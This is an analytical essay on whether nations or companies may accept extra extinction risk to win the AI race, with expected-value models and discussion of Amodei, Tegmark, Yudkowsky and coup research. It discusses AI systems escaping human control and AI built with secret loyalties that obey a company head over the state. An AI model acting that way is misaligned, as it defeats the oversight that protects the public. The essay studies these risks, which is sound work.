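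Early in 2018, Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake or by merging it into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, Musk left the board, and in 2023 he founded a rival company, xAI.

Sutskever's argument is impartial in a way that Altman's original thought was not. If the objection to Google is that one person might end up with unchecked control, it applies to anyone in the same position, including a friend and benefactor. The founders knew each other well and agreed about the danger, yet they could not agree that any one of them was a safe choice. Outsiders have even less reason to accept a founder's claim to be one. The correspondence is imperfect evidence, because the writers were bargaining over power and had reason to present their motives as principled, but the argument does not depend on their sincerity.

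Fear of Google was one reason to found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, but competition with Google later became a reason to give investors a larger role. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports.

The court did not decide whether this betrayed OpenAI's purpose. Musk, a competitor, had brought the most prominent attempt to hold an AI company to its founding mission. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring reversed and damages of $134 billion, or $150 billion according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust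 enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, and Musk announced an appeal.

### AI companies as a danger in themselves

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize power. He begins with the Chinese Communist Party and other governments, then adds AI companies as a further tier of risk, which he admits is awkward for someone who runs one. These companies control huge datacenters, know better than anyone how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but Amodei thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its users.

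If he is right, a company cannot assume that its own success would be good for everyone else. Suppose outsiders value a good success at 100, extinction at 0 and entrenched rule by a company's leaders at 20. Let *p* be the chance that the company's success ends in such rule, and *q* the same chance for its rival. Each project still has a 90% chance of success, so for outsiders

value of own gamble − value of rival's gamble = 0.9 × 80 × (*q* − *p*) = 72(*q* − *p*).

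If the two sets of leaders are equally likely to abuse their power, the two gambles are equally good, and outsiders have no reason to share the company's preference for itself. If the rival's leaders are five percentage points more likely to abuse their power, the company's own gamble is better by 3.6. The company therefore has to show that its leaders are less dangerous than the rival's, and saying it worries about the danger is not enough. Quartz reads the essay partly as a pitch for Anthropic as the one company that worries publicly.

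Amodei ranks the Chinese government as a greater threat than any company, so an American company could accept his ranking and still prefer its own project to Beijing's. The ranking gives it no such reason to prefer its own project to another American company's.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. For companies, Amodei proposes close public scrutiny and open commitments not to do things such as stockpile weapons or let one person use vast computing power without oversight. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses like fraud.

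Anthropic's policy moves partly in this direction by recommending that developers of the most capable systems prevent even their chief executive from getting around the rules on how people may use a model. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Its chief executive and one other officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Outsiders would have better evidence that *p* was low if the company's leaders needed the consent of somebody outside it to relax the limits on their own power.

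## Does whose values prevail matter more than who causes the harm?

The usual argument for letting the United States build powerful AI before China is about what the winner would do with a system that worked. It has little to do with shareholders or with what the US government owes Americans in particular. If the wrong people might end up ruling the world permanently, a government could reasonably care more about preventing that than about whether it would be the one to cause a catastrophe. How much more depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

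### The case for winning

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei points out that dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse an order. Powerful AI could replace them. He imagines swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, and AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. A country could also use such an AI against other countries, and he expects those without one to be helpless. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, because the AI might work out how to find missile submarines, or win through propaganda without giving anyone a clear moment to retaliate. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to using AI this way, and he calls it an "existential imperative" to stop the party from taking the lead.

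Amodei cares much less about who makes the technology. Some people who want to sell American chips to China argue that America wins if the whole world runs on American hardware. He compares selling chips on these grounds to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the missile casings.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and democracies gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese companies catch up and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will influence whose security it protects and whose interests it serves. Some of the paper's evidence is about safety, such as its finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as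 of 2025. That is a reason to think a Chinese project would be riskier, but it gives no reason to prefer an American project when the risks are equal.

The argument is older than either document. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped popularise it with *Situational Awareness* (2024), which held that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. The same year, Amodei proposed what he called an entente, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny chips to its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

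Some of the harms Amodei fears don't by themselves favour an American victory. He thinks AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome inside China, and that several countries with powerful AI could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. If Beijing would entrench its rule over the Chinese people whichever project succeeded, that harm, like extinction, is no reason to prefer either project. It would favour the American project only if America used its success to prevent the repression. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but that is a further prediction about how the winner would behave.

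### Why a victory might be permanent

Past regimes have fallen sooner or later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could allow a regime to last for millions of years.

Several things have kept governments from lasting so far. Foreign armies overthrow them, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, though another analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. New technologies spread new ideas, as the printing press spread Protestantism. Soldiers join revolts or let them happen.

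AGI could remove each of these causes. Earlier founders could leave only a text, but a future founder could leave an AI that understood their values in detail, which the regime could consult about a new technology. Keeping copies in many places and using the error-correcting codes that engineers already use would protect the stored values from accidents. AI systems could then do the work of the regime's officials and soldiers. If the AIs' values might drift as they learned, the regime could restart an unaltered copy for each important decision, or ask many copies and go with the majority. It could also ban philosophy that might change its mind. A regime that already dominated the world could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a rival institution.

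Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They are fairly confident that values could be stored and that a dominant regime could defend itself, but less confident that it could keep its AI systems loyal. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. Holden Karnofsky, who had made a similar claim, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that he had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* goes into far more detail, but its argument is also about technology that does not exist yet.

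Dominance is the hardest part of the argument to take for granted. A country could lead by a year or two without controlling the world, and Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If the contest never ends, the losing side can recover, and a rival's success matters less. Amodei answers that each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. If so, the first country to reach that point could make its values last.

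Lasting values can be good ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that liberal democracy may need some protection against change to survive, and that people might want to make basic rights permanent. But an American government that could make rights permanent could also make its own mistakes permanent. Someone on neither side therefore has reason to care which winner would leave its decisions open to revision, as well as which has better values today.

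### How much extra risk would the claim justify?

Amodei and Anthropic don't quantify their preference, but a simple calculation shows how much risk a preference like theirs would permit. Suppose a state values its own success at 1, a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, a term from mathematical models of technology races. If *e* is 0.2, the state values its rival's success at 0.8. It would then be indifferent between letting a perfectly safe rival succeed and taking a 20% risk of killing everyone to succeed itself.

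Let *p* now be the chance of catastrophe, the same for both projects. The state's own gamble is worth 1 − *p* and its rival's is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), so

value of own gamble − value of rival's gamble = *e*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *e* at 0.2, the difference is 0.18. Any *e* above zero makes the state prefer its own project at equal risk, so the more revealing figure is how much riskier its own project could become before it changed its mind. If *r* is the highest risk it would accept, then 1 − *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), which gives

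*r* = *p* + *e*(1 − *p*).

If the rival's risk of killing everyone is 10%, a state with an *e* of 0.2 would accept a 28% risk to go ahead itself. With an *e* of 0.5, it would accept 55%.

An official who said that a Chinese success would be 80% as good as an American one would seem open-minded, yet on these figures he should be willing to nearly triple the risk of extinction to secure the American one. The additional 18 percentage points would mean more than 1.4 billion expected deaths. At the earlier price of $7,000 per American for each 0.1 points, they would cost about $1.26 million per American. A government that used this *e* on its citizens' behalf would be assuming that avoiding the rival's success was worth that much to each of them.

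At an *e* of 1, the state considers its rival's success as bad as extinction and would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to prevent it. Above 1, it would rather everyone died than see its rival succeed, so it would launch a project certain to kill everyone if nothing else could stop the rival. Some Americans said "better dead than red" during the Cold War. A person can make that choice about their own life, but a government with an *e* above 1 would be making it for people in every other country too, including China and Kenya.

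Much of *e* may come from the fear that a rival's rule would be permanent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state would put *e* at 0.5 if its rival's rule lasted forever and at 0.02 if people could undo it within a few decades, and that it sees a 10% chance of permanence. Its overall *e* is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068,

and the highest risk it would accept falls from 55% to about 16%. An official who treats a feasible lock-in as a certain one could therefore end up accepting several times too much additional danger.

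### How much would authorship have to count?

So far the calculation has given no weight to who causes the catastrophe. To bring that back in, suppose that a state counts a catastrophe of its own making as worse than a rival's by some amount *c*, on the same scale. Its own gamble is then worth (1 − *p*) − *pc*, and it still prefers its own project only while

*c* < *e*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

If *e* is 0.2 and the risk is 10%, the limit is 1.8. This matches the 180 points in the earlier example, where the state's own success was worth 100. If the risk is 50%, the limit is only 0.2.

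| Chance of catastrophe | Limit on *c* if *e* = 0.2 | Limit on *c* if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The limit falls because the state cares about causing a catastrophe only if its own project fails, and about the rival's values only if the rival succeeds. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, success is nine times as likely as failure, so its concern about the rival's values gets nine times the weight. At a 50% risk, the two concerns get equal weight.

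So the claim that values matter more than authorship can be true at one level of risk and false at another, even if the government's principles stay the same. If *e* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, the government should prefer its own project when the risk is below one in six and its rival's when the risk is above that. Two officials who agree completely on how bad dictatorship and killing everyone would be may still disagree about which project should run, only because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

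A state that gives extra weight to its own responsibility for harm would also accept less additional risk. The highest acceptable risk is now (*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (1 + *c*). With *c* at 1, this limit falls from 28% to 14%, so the state would accept 4 additional percentage points of risk instead of 18.

This reasoning assumes that a government may weigh whether it causes the harm itself against other considerations. If the duty not to kill people recklessly limits what anyone may do for the sake of a better outcome, as Korsgaard suggests in her criticism of agent-relative value, then *c* is the wrong way to represent that duty. No value of *e* would then justify the risk, however bad the rival.

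### What if the winner cannot control its system?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the entente a delusion. He argues that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but a race to AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either builds AGI. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks most work on making AI systems safe has trained them not to *say* bad things, which doesn't necessarily stop them from *wanting* bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

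Yudkowsky (2004) made a related point twenty years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, comparing arguments about what aims to give a superintelligence to planning the victory party before the revolution. He argued that what an AI's designers want does not matter until someone solves the technical problem of making the AI keep the aims they chose.

This objection does not require a low *e*. Tegmark could agree that Chinese rule would be terrible and still think that fact almost irrelevant. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% and *e* is 0.5, the state's own gamble is better than its rival's by only 0.025, and a *c* of 0.03 is enough to reverse the preference.

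Advocates of the entente mostly accept that AI might escape human control, but expect to prevent it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the cyber risks that had already appeared. In his January essay, he wrote that there was a good chance that research on understanding and steering AI would succeed in time. Commenters on Tegmark's post sketched plans, but these fall far short of what he wants regulators to demand. He points out that a jet engine's chance of failure may be no more than 0.0001% per hour of flight, and that a reactor's risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. A 10% chance of killing everyone is 100,000 times the reactor limit.

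One commenter thought the disagreement came down to whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. For a single project, these dangers limit each other, because a dictator can use an AI to entrench his rule only if it obeys him. The chance of entrenched rule is therefore the chance that he keeps control of the AI multiplied by the chance that he then abuses it. Anyone who thinks a Chinese system has a 95% chance of escaping control cannot also think it has more than a 5% chance of making the Communist Party's rule permanent. People who warn of both dangers from a Chinese AI need to say how likely they think each one is.

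Tegmark's objection is really that nobody should go ahead, and it does not show that a state should prefer its rival's project to its own. Suppose one of the two projects is certain to go ahead and both are 95% likely to kill everyone. A state that expects even a slightly better outcome from its own project in the remaining 5% then has reason to prefer it, unless it also matters who causes the harm.

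### Must one of them go ahead?

The two-project case rules that out by assumption, but Amodei argues that something like this assumption is true. He writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because the method for building it is simple and others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them.

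Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that reasons that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better that their own group builds it. This argument depends on the claim of inevitability, because someone can prefer their own project to a rival's and still prefer that neither goes ahead.

Suppose that a world in which both sides hold back for now is worth 0.8, since people would keep their lives and could still get many benefits from weaker AI. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the state's own gamble is worth 0.9, and it would go ahead even if its rival were willing to stop. At a 50% risk, its own gamble is worth only 0.5. If *e* is 0.2, its rival's is worth 0.4. If *s* is the chance that the rival would go ahead alone, then holding back is worth

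0.4*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) = 0.8 − 0.4*s*,

which is better than 0.5 unless *s* is above 75%. At that level of risk, a government that had not tried to find out whether its rival would stop could not justify going ahead by saying that the rival probably wouldn't.

Tegmark proposes instead to allow "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to keep AGI off the market until its developers can show that they control it. He thinks the American and Chinese governments would each adopt such rules at home because neither wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. They would then have a common interest in making other countries do the same.

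But a government could set strict standards for commercial products and keep building AGI in secret for its military. It might also accept some risk of losing control of AGI if it was otherwise certain to fall under a rival's power. Tegmark's plan works best if both governments believe that AGI is very likely to escape control, which people dispute. His definition of tool AI also doesn't explain how anyone could tell that a powerful assistant was controllable before releasing it.

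Amodei's own plan suggests that a rival's progress is less fixed than he implies. He believes that denying chips to China would delay it for a few years, and that democracies could use the time to build AI more carefully. If he is right, the United States can lower its risk without giving up its lead, so it would have little reason to accept a 28% risk today. The value of the lead then depends on whether it actually slows down.

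### Trading places

People who say "our values are better" may be making an impartial judgment or expressing an attachment, and they may not know which. They could find out by imagining that China had contested elections and independent courts, while the United States was a one-party state that constantly monitored its citizens. An American official who would then support the Chinese project was judging institutions, while one who would still support the American project cares that it is American and has been citing its institutions to justify that preference.

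Amodei's case mostly holds up in this exchange. He says he singles out China because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state, not out of animus. Democracies with advanced AI are second on his list of threats. He worries that AI would let a few people run a police force or a drone army without the cooperation that governments have always needed, and he notes that safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

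Someone who says they support the American AI project because of the country's elections and courts should support it less as those institutions weaken, and should be able to say in advance what would make them stop. If no election result or court ruling changed their support, it would be hard to believe that elections and courts were the reason for it.

A judgment can survive the exchange and still be wrong. A religious zealot might sincerely want his country's rival to win if the rival adopted his faith and his own country abandoned it. He is impartial between countries, but a Kenyan who does not share his religion still has no reason to welcome his success.

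A more demanding test is to ask what rule you would want your rival to follow, given that your rival is as sure of his values as you are of yours. An American official who thinks that being right about values entitles him to take a 28% risk of killing everyone must expect a Chinese official to claim the same entitlement. If the rule allows only the side that is actually right to take the risk, both sides will think they qualify.

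Yudkowsky's essay contains a sharper version of this test. He imagines a man called Dennis who says that fairness requires the world to belong to Dennis. Yudkowsky then asks what advice a completely selfish person would give the programmer of a superintelligence if that person could not replace Dennis's name with their own. The best general advice would be to ignore anyone who argues like Dennis, because a programmer who listened to such claims would probably give the world to somebody else. By the same reasoning, a government that could not simply name itself as the winner should want developers to ignore claims that "our side should decide".

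### An aim that both sides could accept

Yudkowsky thought the people building the AI are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that each should act as they would want another person to act in their position. So he looked for an aim for the AI that did not depend on who wrote it.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky wanted to extend this idea to what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled objection from 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%,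 so this would not be a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely.

One purpose of the design was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's aims. If American and Chinese engineers would both start the same process, it would matter much less which of them finished first, and *e* would be close to zero on both sides. Even people who are certain of their values should lose little by agreeing. If an argument for those values would convince every open-minded person who heard it, the process ought to arrive at them too. Someone who still refuses either doubts that the argument is that convincing or wants those values to prevail regardless.

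A third explanation is that they distrust the process, perhaps with good reason. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers have to choose its starting point, and that this choice greatly affects everyone. American and Chinese engineers might disagree about what it means to grow up "further together", and neither group could easily check what the other had built. Yudkowsky also warned in 2004 that he might scrap the idea within a year.

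Governments could still make their success less threatening to others without solving that problem. Amodei's entente offers a share of the benefits to countries that stop competing, but the coalition would set the terms and could presumably withdraw them. Limits that a rival could verify and the winner could not later remove would reassure Beijing more. They could also make Americans safer, because if China feared an American success less, it would have less reason to risk American lives to get there first. A government facing a 10% risk from its rival would accept a risk of up to 55% to get there first if its *e* were 0.5, but only 19% if its *e* were 0.1.

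## How much worse would a rival's success be, and can an interested party judge?

A government that accepts extra risk to stop a rival needs some idea of how bad the rival's success would be, but most people who offer an estimate already want one side to win. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) notes that he isn't American but has plenty of American friends, and asks whether he supports the United States over China for merely personal reasons. After comparing the two futures, he still favors the United States, which could mean either that his original view was right or that it biased his comparison.

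### Comfort without moral progress

Delaney thinks some familiar objections to Chinese Communist Party rule matter less in the long run than they seem to. If the party controlled a future with trillions of people, nearly all of them would probably be culturally Han Chinese, so the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs would affect a tiny share of people. The party might relax its censorship once nobody could overthrow it, because tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent. A superintelligent AI might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He therefore tentatively expects most people to live fairly well.

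Delaney is least confident about censorship, since authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when they were secure. His point that minorities would make up very little of the future has a worse problem. The party's forced assimilation would be part of the reason, so a persecution would count for less the more completely it succeeded. Delaney admits that the outcome looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

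His main worry is that moral progress would stop. Over the past few centuries, people have come to give more moral weight to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. A society where people can argue freely is more likely to make the next such change, which might concern animals or conscious computer programs. He attributes China's weaker pluralism to the party rather than to Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more pluralistic. A Chinese-led future could therefore be pleasant for most people and still miss nearly all the value of a better one.

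How much worse this makes a Chinese success depends on guesses that nobody can check. Suppose a pleasant future is worth 1 and an excellent one 1,000. Suppose also that an American success has a 10% chance of leading to the excellent future and a Chinese success a 5% chance, and that both otherwise lead to the pleasant one. The American success is then worth about 101 and the Chinese one about 51, so *e* is roughly 0.5. If the two guesses were swapped, *e* would be about −1, and an American with these values should hope that China succeeds. Someone who counted only how pleasant ordinary lives would be might put *e* close to zero.

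Delaney also describes a future that China dominates, but a Chinese success might not lead to one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that several powers will share control of transformative AI at 74%. If *e* is 0.5 under Chinese domination and zero otherwise, a 26% chance of domination lowers its expected value to 0.13.

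Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, doubted the comparison. Delaney had counted it in the West's favour that his own views, utilitarianism and concern for all sentient beings, are more common there. Dai replied that the views Delaney would hate most, such as the belief that some behaviour or even some thoughts deserve eternal punishment, are also more common in the West. He also doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI, since groups with vast computing power might break away and run space colonies with nobody to restrain them. Despite his family's history with the Communist Party, Dai wrote that he might slightly prefer a future it dominated, though he considered both futures incredibly risky.

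### Who would build a hell?

A future in which someone used AI to torture people forever could be worse than extinction, so even a small difference in its likelihood might outweigh everything else in the comparison. David Althaus answered Dai with evidence from a survey he had run with Clare Harris, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes in full. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084. They dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, did not say they had answered honestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped anyone whose estimates of the percentage of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the percentage who deserve unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110%.

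One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Because people answer such questions carelessly, Althaus and Harris counted only respondents who agreed, separately chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across this and similar questions, Althaus gave figures of about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States. If those figures are right, Dai's worry counts against a Chinese-led future.

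Dai wasn't convinced, because he had found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. He suspected many had clicked at random. Althaus explained that the table included almost all respondents, even those who had failed the checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Dai replied that such a large drop suggested Chinese participants had been much less careful than American ones, and that their remaining answers might still be less reliable.

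Harris answered that random clicking would rarely satisfy all three conditions, and a rough calculation supports her. Three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, "Forever" was the last of 11 options, and almost any position on the slider gave at least 1%. A random clicker would therefore qualify about 4% of the time, well below the rate in either country, so random answers should have lowered those rates. She also said that the results hardly changed when she included everyone who had failed the checks.

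People who agree with whatever a survey proposes are a bigger problem because they would raise the figures. On the hell question alone, 51–57% agreed in the four countries outside the West, compared with 18–20% in the United States and Britain. In Pakistan, where only 13% of participants passed the checks, agreement fell from 51% to 10.5% once the other two conditions applied.

Recruitment may also explain some of the difference. Althaus and Harris recruited their American and British respondents through Prolific, a survey company, and the others through Positly. About 39% of the Americans from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with 14% of a separate American sample from Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to that of the country as a whole. A more religious American sample might have answered differently.

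The survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans, and even weaker evidence of what either government would do, particularly in China, where the public has little say. About one in ten American respondents also met the conditions, so somebody might still want to build a hell after an American success.

### The view from a third country

The foreigner who started the discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought that China's leaders were clearly more intelligent than America's. One participant answered that intelligence is a good sign only in a ruler who cares about you. Another had found that people in China were usually puzzled by the idea that a country might not put itself first, whereas "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals. Someone else doubted that socialism would make China generous to foreigners,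 since Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" even for his own citizens.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers historical evidence for preferring a democracy. By its count, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 and democracies for less than 3%. Its authors say they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain. Such a count may also miss deaths that a democracy causes through others.

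A Chinese-Indonesian scholar raised this problem in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist purges in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers that claimed to stand for freedom. One of the report's authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but argued that this betrayed liberal principles. The CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress, and the government later declassified the documents, so people can now discuss and condemn what happened. Another commenter warned that communists excuse their own history in much the same way.

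The author has a point about self-correction, which the Soviet Union and Mao's China mostly lacked. But it was Americans who did the correcting, and they did it long after the Indonesians were dead. Courts and elections protect the people who can use them, and an Indonesian cannot vote out an American president. Someone in Jakarta deciding whose success to hope for should therefore look at how each country treats people who have no vote in it. America's advantage is smaller by that measure than in how each country treats its own citizens.

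### A party afraid of losing power

The two-project case assumes that the projects are equally dangerous, but people disagree about which government would be better at preventing loss of control. Delaney expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control more likely, partly because China has fewer safety researchers. Also, since the United States is ahead today, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The one advantage he sees is that a Chinese government in control of all its developers could stop them from racing each other.

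Some people argue the opposite because they have such a low opinion of the Chinese Communist Party. They argue that a regime obsessed with keeping power would see a datacentre full of uncontrolled geniuses as an invasion, and could shut the project down without winning over voters or courts. China has already accepted slower progress in AI for the sake of other goals. It turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, and Chinese courts have protected workers from being replaced by AI. A commenter on Delaney's post recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, had met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously. Hinton came away thinking that China was more likely than the United States to act on it.

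These signs are ambiguous, because a government that refuses foreign chips may only want to build up its own chip industry. Officials in an authoritarian state also have strong reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl. An American engineer who noticed that a system was slipping out of control could go to a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would have to tell the party and hope that it listened, since the state might punish anyone who told the public.

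Even if the party would be quicker to stop a rogue system, its reason for doing so should worry everyone else, because a government that fears AI as a threat to its power will want to use an obedient AI to protect that power. In the two-project case, the same fear could reduce the 10% chance of extinction but make the outcomes in the other 90% worse.

### Would "our" success belong to citizens?

Americans who want the United States to win usually picture a success that voters would control through elections. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Like Amodei, they worry that nobody would be left to refuse an order.

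Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey him instead of the law. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, which would appear to serve the state until he told them otherwise. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover, design weapons and break into computers. Among other remedies, they want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

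*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says the danger may be most acute in the United States, where a few companies hold the most advanced AI and some of their leaders have shown erratic judgment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. An elected government may have good reasons to want these companies' help, but a hidden loyalty would do the most damage in military systems.

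The possibility of a coup at home lowers the value of winning. Suppose an American values a success that citizens control at 1, and both a Chinese success and rule by a small American clique at 0.5. If citizens were sure to keep control, *e* would be 0.5, and she would accept up to a 55% risk of extinction from an American project rather than a 10% risk from a Chinese one. If there is a 40% chance that a clique takes over, an American success is worth only 0.8 to her, and the most she would accept falls to about 44%. That is still very high, but a government that wanted to justify such a risk would have to say who would control the AI after it won.

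A race makes this harder, because the need for secrecy and speed is a good reason to let fewer people see what a project is doing. The measures that protect American AI from Chinese spies could also keep Congress from finding out whom the AI obeys.

### The price of thinking yourself safer

People who want their own side to go first often say that it would be more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how strong a motive this belief can be. In his model, two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, which goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe would cost each of them *D*, whoever caused it. Write π_self for the chance that your own system is safe and π_rival for the chance that your rival's is. If you go first, you can expect

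π_self × *V* − (1 − π_self) × *D* − *I*.

If your rival goes first, you win nothing but still bear the risk:

−(1 − π_rival) × *D*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of going first:

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If *D* is 1,000 and you believe your system is one percentage point more likely to be safe, the premium is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. If the cost of deployment is also 10, the premium offsets it, and you would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

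Because *D* multiplies the difference, the premium is largest for those who fear catastrophe most. Someone who put *D* at 10,000 would gain 100 from believing in the same one-point difference. This may help explain why several people who have warned loudly about AI also run companies that build it. Tan points to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all defended their companies as a safeguard against someone worse.

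A saviour premium is justified if the project claiming it really is safer. A Kenyan should also want the safer project to go first, because it is less likely to kill her. But two rivals can each believe they are a point safer than the other, and each then adds 10 to the value of going first, although at least one of them is wrong. In the two-project case, the risks are equal by assumption, so a project that claims any premium has misjudged its own risk or its rival's.

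Tan presents his result as a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. The original curse can occur even if nobody believes they are better than anyone else. Suppose that several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone, and that each takes it if they think it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits by chance, and only one of them has to act. If nine developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system was safe to launch, the chance that at least one would launch is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Real developers read the same research and would make some of the same mistakes, so the real chance would probably be lower.

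Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concluded that people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgment. They could share their evidence first, or defer to what most of the group thinks. Rival companies would find both difficult, since each has secrets to protect and expects the others to exaggerate.

Even when somebody is certain to go ahead, the project that moves first has probably overestimated its own safety. Suppose two projects each have a 90% chance of being safe, and each team's estimate is equally likely to be five points too high or five too low. Three times out of four, the more confident team will put its chance at 95%. A developer that finds itself more confident than everyone else should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake.

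### Bias toward one's own side

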